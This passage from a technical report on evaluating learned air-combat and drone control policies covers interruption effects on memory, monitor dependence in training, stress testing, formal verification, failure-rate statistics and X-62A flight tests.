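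Memory can create a new fault when other software takes control for a while. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, using a simulated drone that had to reach a destination through moving traffic. The drone received the direction of the destination for only five of every 45 steps. With three other aircraft present, a policy without memory reached the destination about 10% of the time, while one with memory did so more than 75% of the time. The policy with memory also exceeded 75% with ten other aircraft.

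The researchers then had another controller take over briefly and hand the drone back. They compared each interrupted flight with an uninterrupted one from the same starting conditions. When the other controller held the heading for two seconds, the interrupted drone failed and the uninterrupted one succeeded in 23% of all pairs. This figure does not subtract the pairs in which only the interrupted drone succeeded, so the net harm may be smaller.

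The problem came partly from the drone's changed position and partly from its memory, which contained observations from manoeuvres the drone had not chosen. To isolate the effect of memory, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory of an interrupted drone into an uninterrupted one without changing its position. The collision rate rose by 4.6%. Resetting the memory at the handover raised the rate further, because the drone also lost useful information. Networks that receive a signal when something else has been in control worked better. The best design cut collisions after an interruption by 74%, with no loss of performance in uninterrupted flights.

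On a combat aircraft, a run-time monitor or another branch of a behaviour tree can take over from the policy, so control may switch back and forth often. If the policy has memory, an evaluator should interrupt it at different moments and for different lengths of time, then observe it for at least several seconds after it regains control. In the drone study, one two-second interruption did more harm than four half-second interruptions.

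### One policy or several

Developers can train one policy that all the aircraft in a formation share, or a separate policy for each aircraft. In the Brazilian study, PPO's reward levelled off sooner when both friendly aircraft learned with a shared policy than when only the leader learned. Dantas and colleagues say this is because two learning aircraft supply twice as much experience for each update. But the wingman followed hand-written rules in the leader-only version, so the task was different too. A controlled test would compare the shared policy with two separate policies trained for the same two aircraft.

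Aircraft that share a policy also share its faults. If the policy turns the wrong way in some situation, every aircraft in that situation turns the wrong way, and an enemy who finds the weakness can exploit it against the whole formation. Separate policies may fail in different ways, but the evaluator has more policies and more combinations of them to test. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics* uses a compromise, with one attack policy and one escape policy for each type of aircraft.

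*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compared a commander that directs several trained policies with a single network that does everything. The commander's side won more than 80% of fights, even with ten aircraft on each side, whereas the single network tended to fail against strong opponents. The commander system also had step-by-step training and pre-trained manoeuvres, which the single network lacked. The paper does not test these elements separately, so having a commander direct separate policies may account for only part of the advantage.

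### Training with the monitor switched on

A run-time monitor can also operate during training to stop the policy from breaking safety limits as it learns, but the policy may then come to depend on the monitor for safety. To test this, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents, ten seeds for each of 88 designs, on a pendulum task and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. They then tested the trained agents with the monitor on and off.

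The table shows the success rates of agents trained with PPO and one type of monitor. This monitor simulates a backup manoeuvre and switches to it if the agent's next action would make recovery impossible. In some training runs, the agent lost a little reward whenever the monitor overrode its action.

| Task | Penalty for using the monitor | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
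| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |

Agents learned to rely on the monitor in only some designs, and within one design this could vary with the random seed. The penalty made reliance less likely but did not rule it out.

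Agents can depend on a monitor even if their success rate barely changes when it is turned off. With another monitor, which checks the spacecraft's state against limits calculated in advance, agents trained without the penalty docked 85% of the time with the monitor on and 83% with it off. But the monitor intervened at 242 of about 349 steps in an average run, and with it off, the agents broke the limits at about two thirds of all steps. Agents trained with the penalty needed the monitor about once per run and had a similar success rate.

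Overall, Hamilton and colleagues got the most reliable results by training without a monitor and penalising the agent for breaking the limits. If training has to stay within the limits, they recommend a monitor with a penalty for using it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a benefit from the monitor. Its controllers learned to wait as long as possible between commands, and their average wait was 1.27 to 1.84 times as long with a monitor as without one. But the test removed the monitor from both training and use, so it does not show whether controllers trained with a monitor come to depend on it.

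Although none of these tasks is air combat, they justify testing any combat policy in the same simulated fights with the monitor on and off, and counting the interventions and broken limits. If the monitor has to intervene constantly, there is no margin for its own errors.

### A study with 40 training runs

Because design choices can affect one another, developers learn more by testing all their combinations than by changing one at a time. Suppose they want to compare PPO with SAC, five decisions a second with ten, and heading commands with stick commands. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 designs, and five seeds for each make 40 runs. At the average times Dantas and colleagues report for the two algorithms, the study would take

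(20 × 6.77) + (20 × 5.72) ≈ 250 hours

or a little over ten days on one machine. The real time could be quite different, because the Brazilian policy held each command for about five seconds and did not use the stick. The developers also have to decide what to keep equal. A run of 500,000 decisions covers about 14 hours of simulated flight at ten decisions a second and 28 hours at five.

Each finished policy then flies the same set of fights against opponents held out from training. Here are invented average win rates over the five seeds:

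| Algorithm | Heading, 5 per second | Heading, 10 per second | Stick, 5 per second | Stick, 10 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 78% | 66% | 50% | 62% |
| SAC | 70% | 58% | 42% | 54% |

To summarise how much each choice matters, the developers can calculate its share of the variance:

share of X = Var(E[Y|X]) ÷ Var(Y)

Y is the win rate of one run and X is one design choice, such as the type of command. E[Y|X] is the average win rate for each option of X, and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Statisticians call this share the first-order Sobol index. A share of 0 means that the average win rate is the same for every option, and a share of 1 means that the choice fully determines the win rate.

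Policies with heading commands win 68% on average, and those with stick commands win 52%. Both averages are 8 points from the overall mean of 60%, so their variance is 8² = 64. If the variance of all 40 results is 160, the type of command accounts for 64 ÷ 160 = 40% of it. The two algorithms average 64% and 56%, each 4 points from the mean, so the choice of algorithm accounts for 4² ÷ 160 = 10%.

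By itself, the decision rate accounts for none of the variance, because doubling it lowers the heading policies' average by 12 points and raises the stick policies' by 12, which leaves the overall average at 60%. This interaction accounts for another 22.5% of the variance. The remaining 27.5% is variation between runs of the same design, mostly from the seeds. Developers who had tested the rate only with heading commands would have concluded that slower is better, which is wrong for the stick.

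Every run contributes to all three comparisons. With this much variation between seeds, a comparison of 20 runs against 20 has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 8-point difference between the algorithms is unlikely to be due to chance. With five runs against five, the standard error would be about 4 points and the same difference would be borderline.

Each factor's share of the variance applies only to the options tested and the measure chosen. Comparing 1 decision a second with 50 could give the decision rate a much larger share. The type of command might have little effect on wins but a large effect on near misses, so the developers should repeat the calculation for each kind of dangerous decision. They should also look at the individual runs, because one bad seed among 40 may hardly change the variance.

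### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's two Collaborative Combat Aircraft designs, crashed shortly after take-off in California. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, a joint review with the Air Force approved the changes, and flights resumed by 21 May.

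No public account attributes the YFQ-42A crash to a learned policy. *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) explains that the autopilot is part of the flight software, which is separate from the mission software that chooses manoeuvres. The crash is therefore not evidence about the safety of learned tactics.

The autopilot was new and designed for high g and snap turns. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, said it had flown about 43 sorties, compared with close to 700,000 for the company's standard autopilot on aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard. The new autopilot also limits commands to protect the aircraft and adjusts those limits with speed, which Alexander described as "really complicated".

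Trimble calls it an inversion autopilot, which uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backwards from the desired motion to the control movements that produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or centre of gravity, the control movements can be wrong even when the command is sensible. Both change as a combat aircraft burns fuel and releases missiles.

A learned policy that commands such an autopilot relies on those calculations every time it turns. Chai and colleagues' results show how much worse a policy can perform when only the controller below it changes, even though their PID controller was working properly. An evaluator should therefore test the policy in simulation with the wrong weight and centre of gravity set in the autopilot. The test software should record the policy's command, the autopilot's output and the aircraft's response separately, because developers may otherwise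 retrain a policy to fix an autopilot fault, or blame the autopilot for the policy's bad decision.

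## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

The checks described so far vary something the evaluator already suspects, such as a delay, a reward weight or an aircraft's centre of gravity. A policy can also fail in a combination of circumstances that nobody suspected. Sparrow and colleagues expect testers to need efficient ways to search for such combinations, and warn that even an efficient search may not be enough.

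Finding a failure and estimating how often it occurs require different tests. One simulated collision shows that the policy can collide. A search program may look for collisions in very unlikely situations, so the share of its runs that end in a collision is not the collision rate. To estimate that rate, testers have to sample situations in proportions they can relate to real use. When they do, a rare failure may not appear even in thousands of runs.

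### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls influences on the tested software, such as wind, sensor errors or the movements of other aircraft. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, call these influences disturbances. At each time step the program chooses a disturbance, the simulator moves on, and the program receives a reward:

during the run: log(probability of the chosen disturbance)

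at the end, after a failure: a large fixed bonus

at the end, without a failure: −(miss distance)

The miss distance guides the search before the program has found any failure, because a pass at 600 feet scores better than one at 2,000 feet. The logarithm steers the search toward likely failures. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable path to failure has the highest total. Suppose one path to a collision needs a single gust with a probability of 1 in 100, and another needs three sensor errors, each with a probability of 1 in 10. If the two paths are otherwise equally likely, the logarithms for these events add up to −4.6 and −6.9, and the program reports the path with the gust.

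Without this term, the search could return useless results. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, so a search that ignores probability can nearly always produce a crash. An opponent trained only to beat the policy, like the one that defeated the Go program KataGo, has the same limitation.

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. The search simulates the same encounter many times and builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. In each simulation, it favours branches that earned high rewards, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and sometimes adds a new branch. When it reaches a situation outside the tree, it adds it and finishes the encounter with random disturbances. It then updates its reward estimates for the branches it used. At the end, it returns the path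 with the highest total reward.

The search program needs no information about how the tested software works. Lee and colleagues received the software they tested from the US Federal Aviation Administration as a compiled program whose internal state they could not see. Their search program therefore controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random numbers, and returned to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds. An evaluator could test a company's mission software this way without its source code, provided the simulation repeats exactly. A simulation with Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent might not repeat exactly across computers with different graphics processors, since the type of processor sometimes determined whether the agent won.

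### Near collisions with ACAS X

The tested software was a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The simulated pilots always obeyed, responding five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after any later one. The simulated sensors made no errors. The search program controlled the rest of the pilots' flying. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

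The program simulated 2,000 flights with two aircraft from each of 100 starting positions, and found a near collision from 18 of those positions. With three aircraft and 1,000 flights per position, it found a near collision from 25 of 100 positions. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random sampling found no near collisions in the same computing time.

In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb. The pilot's aircraft was then below the other one and climbed towards it. In some three-aircraft cases, the software coordinated the aircraft in pairs, and all three received conflicting messages. It then gave them all the same vertical speed, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it. The fault matters for uncrewed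 formations because a method of keeping pairs of aircraft apart can pass every two-aircraft test and still fail with three.

Lee and colleagues drew starting positions that were likely to lead to a near collision, then searched each one for a failure, so 18 in 100 is not a failure rate. For the other 82 starts, the search does not show whether a near collision was impossible or the program failed to find one. The search could not find failures caused by sensor errors or disobedient pilots, because the simulation did not include either.

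A variant of the method compares two systems by running both in parallel and rewarding the search program when one fails and the other does not. From 2,700 starts, Lee and colleagues found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X had a near collision and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. The reverse search found 39 on which only TCAS had one. ACAS X was safer overall, but the 28 cases showed its developers where it was worse, for example when its later alerts left too little time for aircraft that were climbing or descending fast. An air force could use the same method to compare a new policy with the one it already flies.

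For an air combat policy, the disturbances could include gusts, gaps in the radar track and the opponent's manoeuvres, and the failure could be a collision or a shot at a friendly aircraft. Engineers can measure how likely a gust is, but an enemy who learns that an unusual turn defeats the policy will use it every time. Evaluators should therefore run one search that weights all disturbances by probability and another that lets the opponent fly any manoeuvre its aircraft can perform.

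### Where behaviour changes abruptly

Boundary search looks for pairs of nearly identical situations with different outcomes. If a policy breaks off an attack when the enemy is 20 miles away but continues at 19.9 miles, a boundary lies between those distances. Tests far from any boundary tend to confirm what the evaluator already expects.

Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, developed such a search for uncrewed underwater vehicles. The program first runs a random batch of scenarios. It then scores each proposed new scenario using its nearest neighbours among those already run:

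value of a test = (variation in the neighbours' outcomes)^g × (average distance to the neighbours)^v

Variation is high near a boundary, and distance is high in regions that the program has hardly tested. The exponents g and v set the balance between the two. The program runs the scenarios with the highest values, updates the scores and repeats. Finally, it lists the closest pairs of scenarios with different outcomes.

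Mullins tested the boundary search on a simulated vehicle that had to visit several areas, send data within a time window and return home. The scenarios varied 18 parameters, including the start time and the positions of obstacles. Mullins submitted a million runs for the boundary search and another million spread evenly over the possible scenarios, of which about 880,000 and 850,000 respectively were valid. The four possible outcomes gave six types of boundary, one for each pair of outcomes. Compared with the even spread, the search placed at least 50% more of its samples on each of the five rarer types. The pairs of samples on either side of a boundary were only 4% to 8% closer together, so even a million runs gave a coarse picture of 18 parameters.

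The search needs many more samples as the number of parameters grows. On an artificial problem, it needed fewer than 1,000 samples to locate the boundaries with two parameters, but more than 10,000 to cover 90% of them with three. An air combat evaluator should therefore begin with the few conditions that earlier tests found most important. Random outcomes also hinder the search because they resemble boundaries. When Mullins added enough noise to the artificial problem, the search did no better than spreading the samples evenly.

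In November 2017, Mullins's team tested five boundary pairs on a real vehicle in the water. The simulator's tide data had almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle's speed also differed from its simulated speed. One pair, which tested whether the vehicle would enter a forbidden area, behaved as predicted. In two others, both runs fell on the same side of the boundary until the team changed the starting fuel or the length of the time window. The team had expected such shifts because it had simulated 2,000 small variations of each test beforehand. To confirm a boundary in flight, testers should choose two points further apart than the simulator's likely error.

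Developers can also retrain a system on the situations a search finds. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) collected situations in which a driving network was just beginning to misbehave, added them to its training data and retrained it. On separate test tracks, the retrained network succeeded up to three times as often as the original.

### Proving that a decision cannot occur

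Formal verification can prove that a precisely stated property holds for every input in a given range. A search cannot prove this, however long it runs. The verifier looks for an input in the range that breaks the property. It either finds one, which gives the developers an example of the fault, or proves that none exists.

The difficulty comes from the network's nodes. Many networks use ReLU nodes, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For example, a node might output max(0, 2x − 1), where x is between 0 and 2. To prove that the output never exceeds 3, the verifier considers two cases. If 2x − 1 is negative, the output is 0. Otherwise it is 2x − 1, which is at most 3. Each further node can double the number of cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this exponential growth limits the size of network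 a verifier can handle.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that avoids most of this case-by-case checking. It lets a node's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, corrects the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a node into two cases only when the corrections do not resolve it. The method could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, which uses 45 small neural networks. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU nodes, so checking every case separately could mean checking up to 2³⁰⁰ cases.

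The verifier proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the uncrewed one, with both aircraft moving at more than 950 feet per second. It also found an input for which one network violated another property. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, that network should have either repeated the advice or reported that the conflict was over, but it did neither.

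Later verifiers have checked image networks with millions of weights, usually for very small changes to a single image. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. The computation required depends on the range of inputs as well as the size of the network, because many nodes can take only one of their two cases when the range is narrow.

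Some air combat policies have two inner layers of 256 nodes, or 512 in all, which is not much larger than an ACAS Xu network. If they use ReLU nodes, a verifier could check a property such as "never fire at a target labelled friendly" over a limited range of situations. But the proof would cover only one decision at a time. It would not show that the label is correct, or that a series of individually acceptable turns keeps two aircraft apart. Proving that the aircraft stay apart would also require a mathematical model of both aircraft and everything that affects them. Lee and colleagues note that such proofs often require simplifying the model or covering only part of the system.

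### Explaining the agent's choices

A search result shows what the agent did, but developers also need to know why. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) argue that testers who cannot see how a system makes decisions cannot infer what it will do in untested situations.

Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent*, used reward decomposition for this purpose. Training normally produces a single estimate of the future reward for each action. With decomposition, it produces one estimate for each group of reward terms. Here is an invented example:

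| Expected reward from | Hard turn | Gentle turn |
|---|---|---|
| Angle to the opponent | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | −3 | 1 |
| Safe altitude | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

The agent chooses the gentle turn because it predicts that the hard turn would lose too much speed. If a pilot disagrees, for instance because the hard turn would win the fight before the lost speed mattered, the developers know to examine the reward for speed.

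*Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade et al., 2024) extended the approach from single decisions to an agent's tactics across different situations, and reports that it identified strengths and weaknesses in those tactics. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci et al., 2025) adapted several explanation methods to simulated fights with more than one learning agent.

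The main objection is that a plausible explanation may not show the true cause. The table in the example contains the agent's estimates, and the hard turn may actually lose less speed than they suggest. The table also lists goals rather than inputs, so it doesn't show whether the low estimate for speed came from the altitude reading or from a cue unrelated to speed. If a separate network estimates the reward, the table may not show why the network that chooses actions picked the turn.

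Porter and colleagues recommend that testers obtain a model of what causes a system's decisions and then check it. A reward table can supply such a model. If the table indicates that the agent avoided a hard turn to save speed, testers can repeat the situation with a faster aircraft. The agent should then turn hard more often. If its choice does not change over a wide range of speeds, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

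A simpler check, which doesn't require explaining the agents' decisions, is to let identical agents fight each other from symmetrical positions, as Hasanzade, Saldiran and colleagues (2023) did in *Analyzing RL Agent Competency in Air Combat*. Neither agent should have an advantage, so a lopsided result suggests that training did not explore some positions properly. This test works even when nobody knows the best manoeuvre, but it cannot detect a fault that affects both sides equally, such as always flying too low.

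### How many runs without a failure?

Suppose the searches find nothing that the developers cannot fix, and the evaluator now wants to limit how often the policy fails. The simplest method is to run many independent trials and count the failures. If the policy fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The evaluator looks for the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

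upper limit on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this limit, the policy would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. Statisticians express this as 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. To find how many trials a given limit requires, the evaluator solves for n instead. For a rate of 1 in 1,000,

n = log 0.05 ÷ log 0.999 = 2,994.2

which rounds up to 2,995 trials.

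| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If n trials produce no failures, the limit for small rates is roughly 3 ÷ n, so showing a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. A limit of 1 in a million would require about three million trials. If one failure occurs, the evaluator needs about 4,740 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the limit of 1 in 1,000.

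The trials must be independent. If a deterministic simulator repeats the same fight 2,995 times, the evaluator has one trial. The formula also assumes that nobody chose the policy because it passed. Suppose developers test 20 policies, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Only a new test of the policy that passed counts as evidence, as with the best of several seeds.

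### Sampling dangerous situations more often

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs. Testers deliberately include more of the situations they consider dangerous, then correct for having done so. Lee and colleagues mention it as an established way to speed up the discovery of rare events. The estimate is

failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (p ÷ q) over all the runs that failed

Here p is the probability that the run's situation occurs in use, and q is the probability that it occurs in the test. If testers make a situation 50 times as common in the test as in use, each failure in that situation counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

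Suppose a policy loses its opponent's track for several seconds in 1% of fights, and the testers suspect that this causes collisions. They simulate 1,000 fights and make the track drop out in half of them. The weight of a fight with a dropout is 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. The weight of a fight without one is 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. If 25 of the fights with a dropout end in a collision and none of the others do, the estimate is

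25 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0005

or one collision in 2,000 fights. The standard error is about 0.0001. An ordinary random sample would need roughly 51,000 fights to reach the same precision, and one of only 1,000 fights would probably contain no collision at all.

The estimate is this precise only if the testers suspected the right situation. They simulated only 500 fights without a dropout. None of these had a collision, but by the zero-failure formula their collision rate could still be as high as 0.6%, 12 times the estimate for all fights. A single collision in those fights would have added 1.98 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.002, and raised the estimate fivefold. The evaluator should therefore report the fights without a dropout separately, with their own upper limit. Testers must also never set q to zero for a situation in which a failure could occur, because the estimate would omit that failure.

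Adaptive stress testing and importance sampling work well together. Testers can use the search to decide which situations to sample more often, then use the weights to turn the resulting failures into a rate. They cannot apply the usual weighting formula to the search program's own runs, because the formula does not account for the program changing its choices as it learns.

### The rate depends on the scenarios and the simulator

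Every failure rate is an average over a particular mix of situations. The evaluations of ACAS X show how much the mix matters. Lee and colleagues list the share of simulated encounters that ended in a near collision, using the same versions of the software on three sets of encounters:

| Set of encounters | Number of encounters | With TCAS | With ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 0.022% | 0.017% |
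| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.044% | 0.036% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% |

ACAS X did better than TCAS on every set, but its rate was more than 100 times higher on SA01 than on LLCEM. More encounters would have made each rate more precise without bringing the two closer together. The LLCEM encounters come from a statistical model of radar data covering US airspace. No comparable record exists for future air combat, so an evaluator should calculate the rate for several plausible mixes of encounters.

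The zero-failure limit has the same weakness because it applies only to the mix of fights the testers sampled. Suppose a policy always fails in one situation, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising in each test fight. A test of 2,995 fights has a 74% chance of never including that situation, so the policy will probably pass. If the enemy then creates the situation in one fight out of 20, the failure rate in use is at least 5%.

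In importance sampling, the assumed mix of situations determines p. If tracks drop out in 5% of real fights instead of the assumed 1%, the collision rate in the example rises from 0.0005 to 0.0025. The testers can correct the estimate by changing the weights, without running new simulations, but only for situations they have already simulated.

More runs also cannot correct an error in the simulator. If one real flight in 200 involves a type of sensor error that the simulator lacks, and the policy always fails when it occurs, the real failure rate is at least 0.5%, even if three million simulated flights produce no failures. The limit of 1 in a million from those flights would be valid only for the simulated aircraft. The evaluator should therefore state the simulator version and the mix of scenarios next to any failure rate.

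### When aircraft fail together

An air force may accept losing one uncrewed aircraft, but losing a whole formation is a different matter. If four aircraft each fail in 1% of missions and their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same mission is

0.01⁴ = 0.00000001

or once in 100 million missions. If the four run identical software and meet the same situation, they may all fail whenever one does, which is in 1% of missions. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same time across a whole force.

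Tests on single aircraft cannot distinguish these cases, because each aircraft fails 1% of the time in both. Identical aircraft can even look safer if the measure is how often at least one of the four fails, which is 3.9% of missions if failures are independent but only 1% if the aircraft always fail together.

Real formations probably fall in between, since the aircraft fly in different positions and receive slightly different inputs. But even if only a small proportion of failures have a shared cause, they account for most of the cases in which all the aircraft fail together. Suppose a tenth of each aircraft's failures come from a cause that affects all four at once, such as a wrong target label sent over the datalink. All four then fail together in at least 0.1% of missions, 100,000 times as often as the calculation that assumes independent failures predicts.

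Shared causes also affect the number of independent trials, so it is safer to count missions than individual aircraft. Suppose four identical aircraft fly 750 simulated missions without a failure. If all four always succeed or fail together, the testers have only 750 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.4%. Counting each aircraft separately would wrongly give 3,000 trials and a limit of 0.1%.

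Using different policies in one formation can help, but it does not guarantee that they will fail independently. Two policies trained in the same faulty simulator may share its errors, much as two separately built AlphaDogfight agents both learned to attack head-on.

Evaluators therefore have to test the formation as a whole and record how many aircraft fail in each mission. Porter and colleagues recommend testing interacting agents together, both live and in simulation, to look for unexpected behaviour caused by their interaction. An evaluator can also take a failure that adaptive stress testing found in one aircraft and place the other three in nearly the same situation. The evaluator can then make small changes to their positions, speeds and sensor errors to measure how different the situations must be before the aircraft stop failing together. If all four still fail when they are miles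 apart, spreading out the formation will not protect it.

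## Testing the behaviour in flight

Simulated fights show only how an agent flies a simulated aircraft, however many of them testers run. Flight exposes the agent to real air, real delays and sometimes real sensors, but a flight campaign may produce only a few dozen engagements. Testers therefore run cheaper and safer tests first.

### The order of work

Testing begins on the ground. Engineers run the agent on the computer the aircraft will carry, feed it simulated sensor messages, and check that its commands come out on time, in the right units and with the right sign. They then install it in the parked aircraft and make sure the pilot can switch it off. Before the X-62A's infrared intercepts in April 2026, Lockheed Martin took three months to integrate the agents with the jet and test them on the ground.

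The first flights usually test basic control rather than tactics. The US Navy and Shield AI began this way with the BQM-177A, a jet-powered target drone. In August 2025, they tested simple autonomous behaviours and the software that steers the drone, according to the Navy's aircraft development command (NAVAIR, 2026). In December, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two of the drones in a test that combined real and simulated participants (Shield AI, 2026).

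Once basic control works, the agent fights simulated opponents and then real aircraft, first at a safe distance and then closer. Tests with several aircraft flying together come last. Each stage adds one new danger, so when something goes wrong, engineers have fewer possible causes to examine.

Developers sometimes skip a stage. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which included the AlphaDogfight Trials, had planned to fly its agents in smaller aircraft before a full-size jet. It went straight to the X-62A, which DARPA says saved a year or more.

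### Real aircraft against simulated threats

In a test against a simulated opponent, a computer calculates where the opponent would be in the real airspace and sends that position to the agent, as a sensor or datalink would. The real jet manoeuvres in empty sky, so nobody gets hurt if the agent flies through its opponent. Testers can also repeat the engagement from the same starting point. Engineers use the term "live, virtual and constructive" for the combination of real aircraft (live), people in simulators (virtual) and computer-controlled forces (constructive).

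Simulated targets also help to locate a fault. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes flights by a small interceptor whose policy was trained in simulation. The interceptor had trouble keeping a real moving aircraft in view, so when an attempt failed, the researchers could not tell whether the policy or the sensing was at fault. They replaced the aircraft with a virtual target, which was stationary in six engagements and moving in eight. The policy could intercept the virtual target, so they concluded that its flying had transferred from simulation to reality.

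The flights with virtual targets revealed another fault. In training, each engagement ended when the interceptor reached its target, but in flight it continued. In three of the six engagements with a stationary target, the interceptor passed through the target and then manoeuvred aggressively to get it back in view. The researchers also suspected that a poor estimate of the target's position had affected one result, but they could not check because they had not recorded the estimate. An evaluator of a combat agent should record everything the policy receives and specify what the agent must do once a fight is over.

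Like the simulated missile in Have Remy, a simulated opponent does not test the agent's sensors. It also produces no wake for the jet to fly through, and it can fight only in the ways its software allows.

### The Air Combat Evolution flights

The Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA each had a programme that shared the X-62A for the first flights by AI agents. The laboratory counts 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. Its agents fought one-against-one engagements beyond visual range, while DARPA's agents, from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, flew dogfights. All the opponents and weapons were simulated, but the agents stayed within the real airspace boundaries, as required.

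Engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes, or update an agent from its flight data and fly it again within hours. Trimble reports in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that DARPA's four agents were tested over a 17-hour period. The 17 hours are probably flying time, since DARPA describes flights over several days.

DARPA did not specify how these flights differed from simulation, but officials later said the simulator had no rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but those wins may have depended on turns that would have damaged a real jet. Developers added the rules before live flight. Another correction, the limit on closing speed before a gun shot, came from pilots who watched Shield AI's agent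 in the air.

Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight. Kohler appears to count all the flights up to and including the dogfights, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began. Either way, the flights tested different versions of the software, so an evaluator cannot treat them as 21 trials of one agent.

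In September 2023 the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot over Edwards Air Force Base. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* describes a series of trials over a couple of weeks. The AI agent first flew defensively and then attacked, including in nose-to-nose engagements. Some fights began with one aircraft at a disadvantage.

The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Kohler. That is probably their combined speed, and if so, they would have collided 1.1 seconds later had neither turned. The agents in the real jet kept a far larger margin than the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, which had sometimes passed within 100 feet of its simulated opponents.

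The published results concern safety. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Officials withheld the number of wins and losses on national security grounds. Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School, said only that the agents "performed well in general".

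DARPA's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, argued that asking who won misses much of what the tests accomplished. That is reasonable for a programme meant to show that a learned agent can fly a fighter safely, but an evaluator also needs to know whether the agent's decisions were effective, and no public figures show this. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes a May 2024 flight in which the secretary sat in the X-62A while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour, but that flight did not add any such figures.

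The programme also studied whether pilots would trust an agent enough to let it dogfight while they managed the wider battle. Test pilots flew L-29 training jets with cockpit sensors that measured their physical reactions. These measurements can show whether a pilot is at ease, but a pilot may be at ease with an agent that is about to make a mistake.

### What a safety trip hides

The X-62A's safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the agent, stabilises the jet and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers call this a safety trip. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be "disconcerting" because at first the situation still seems to be getting worse.

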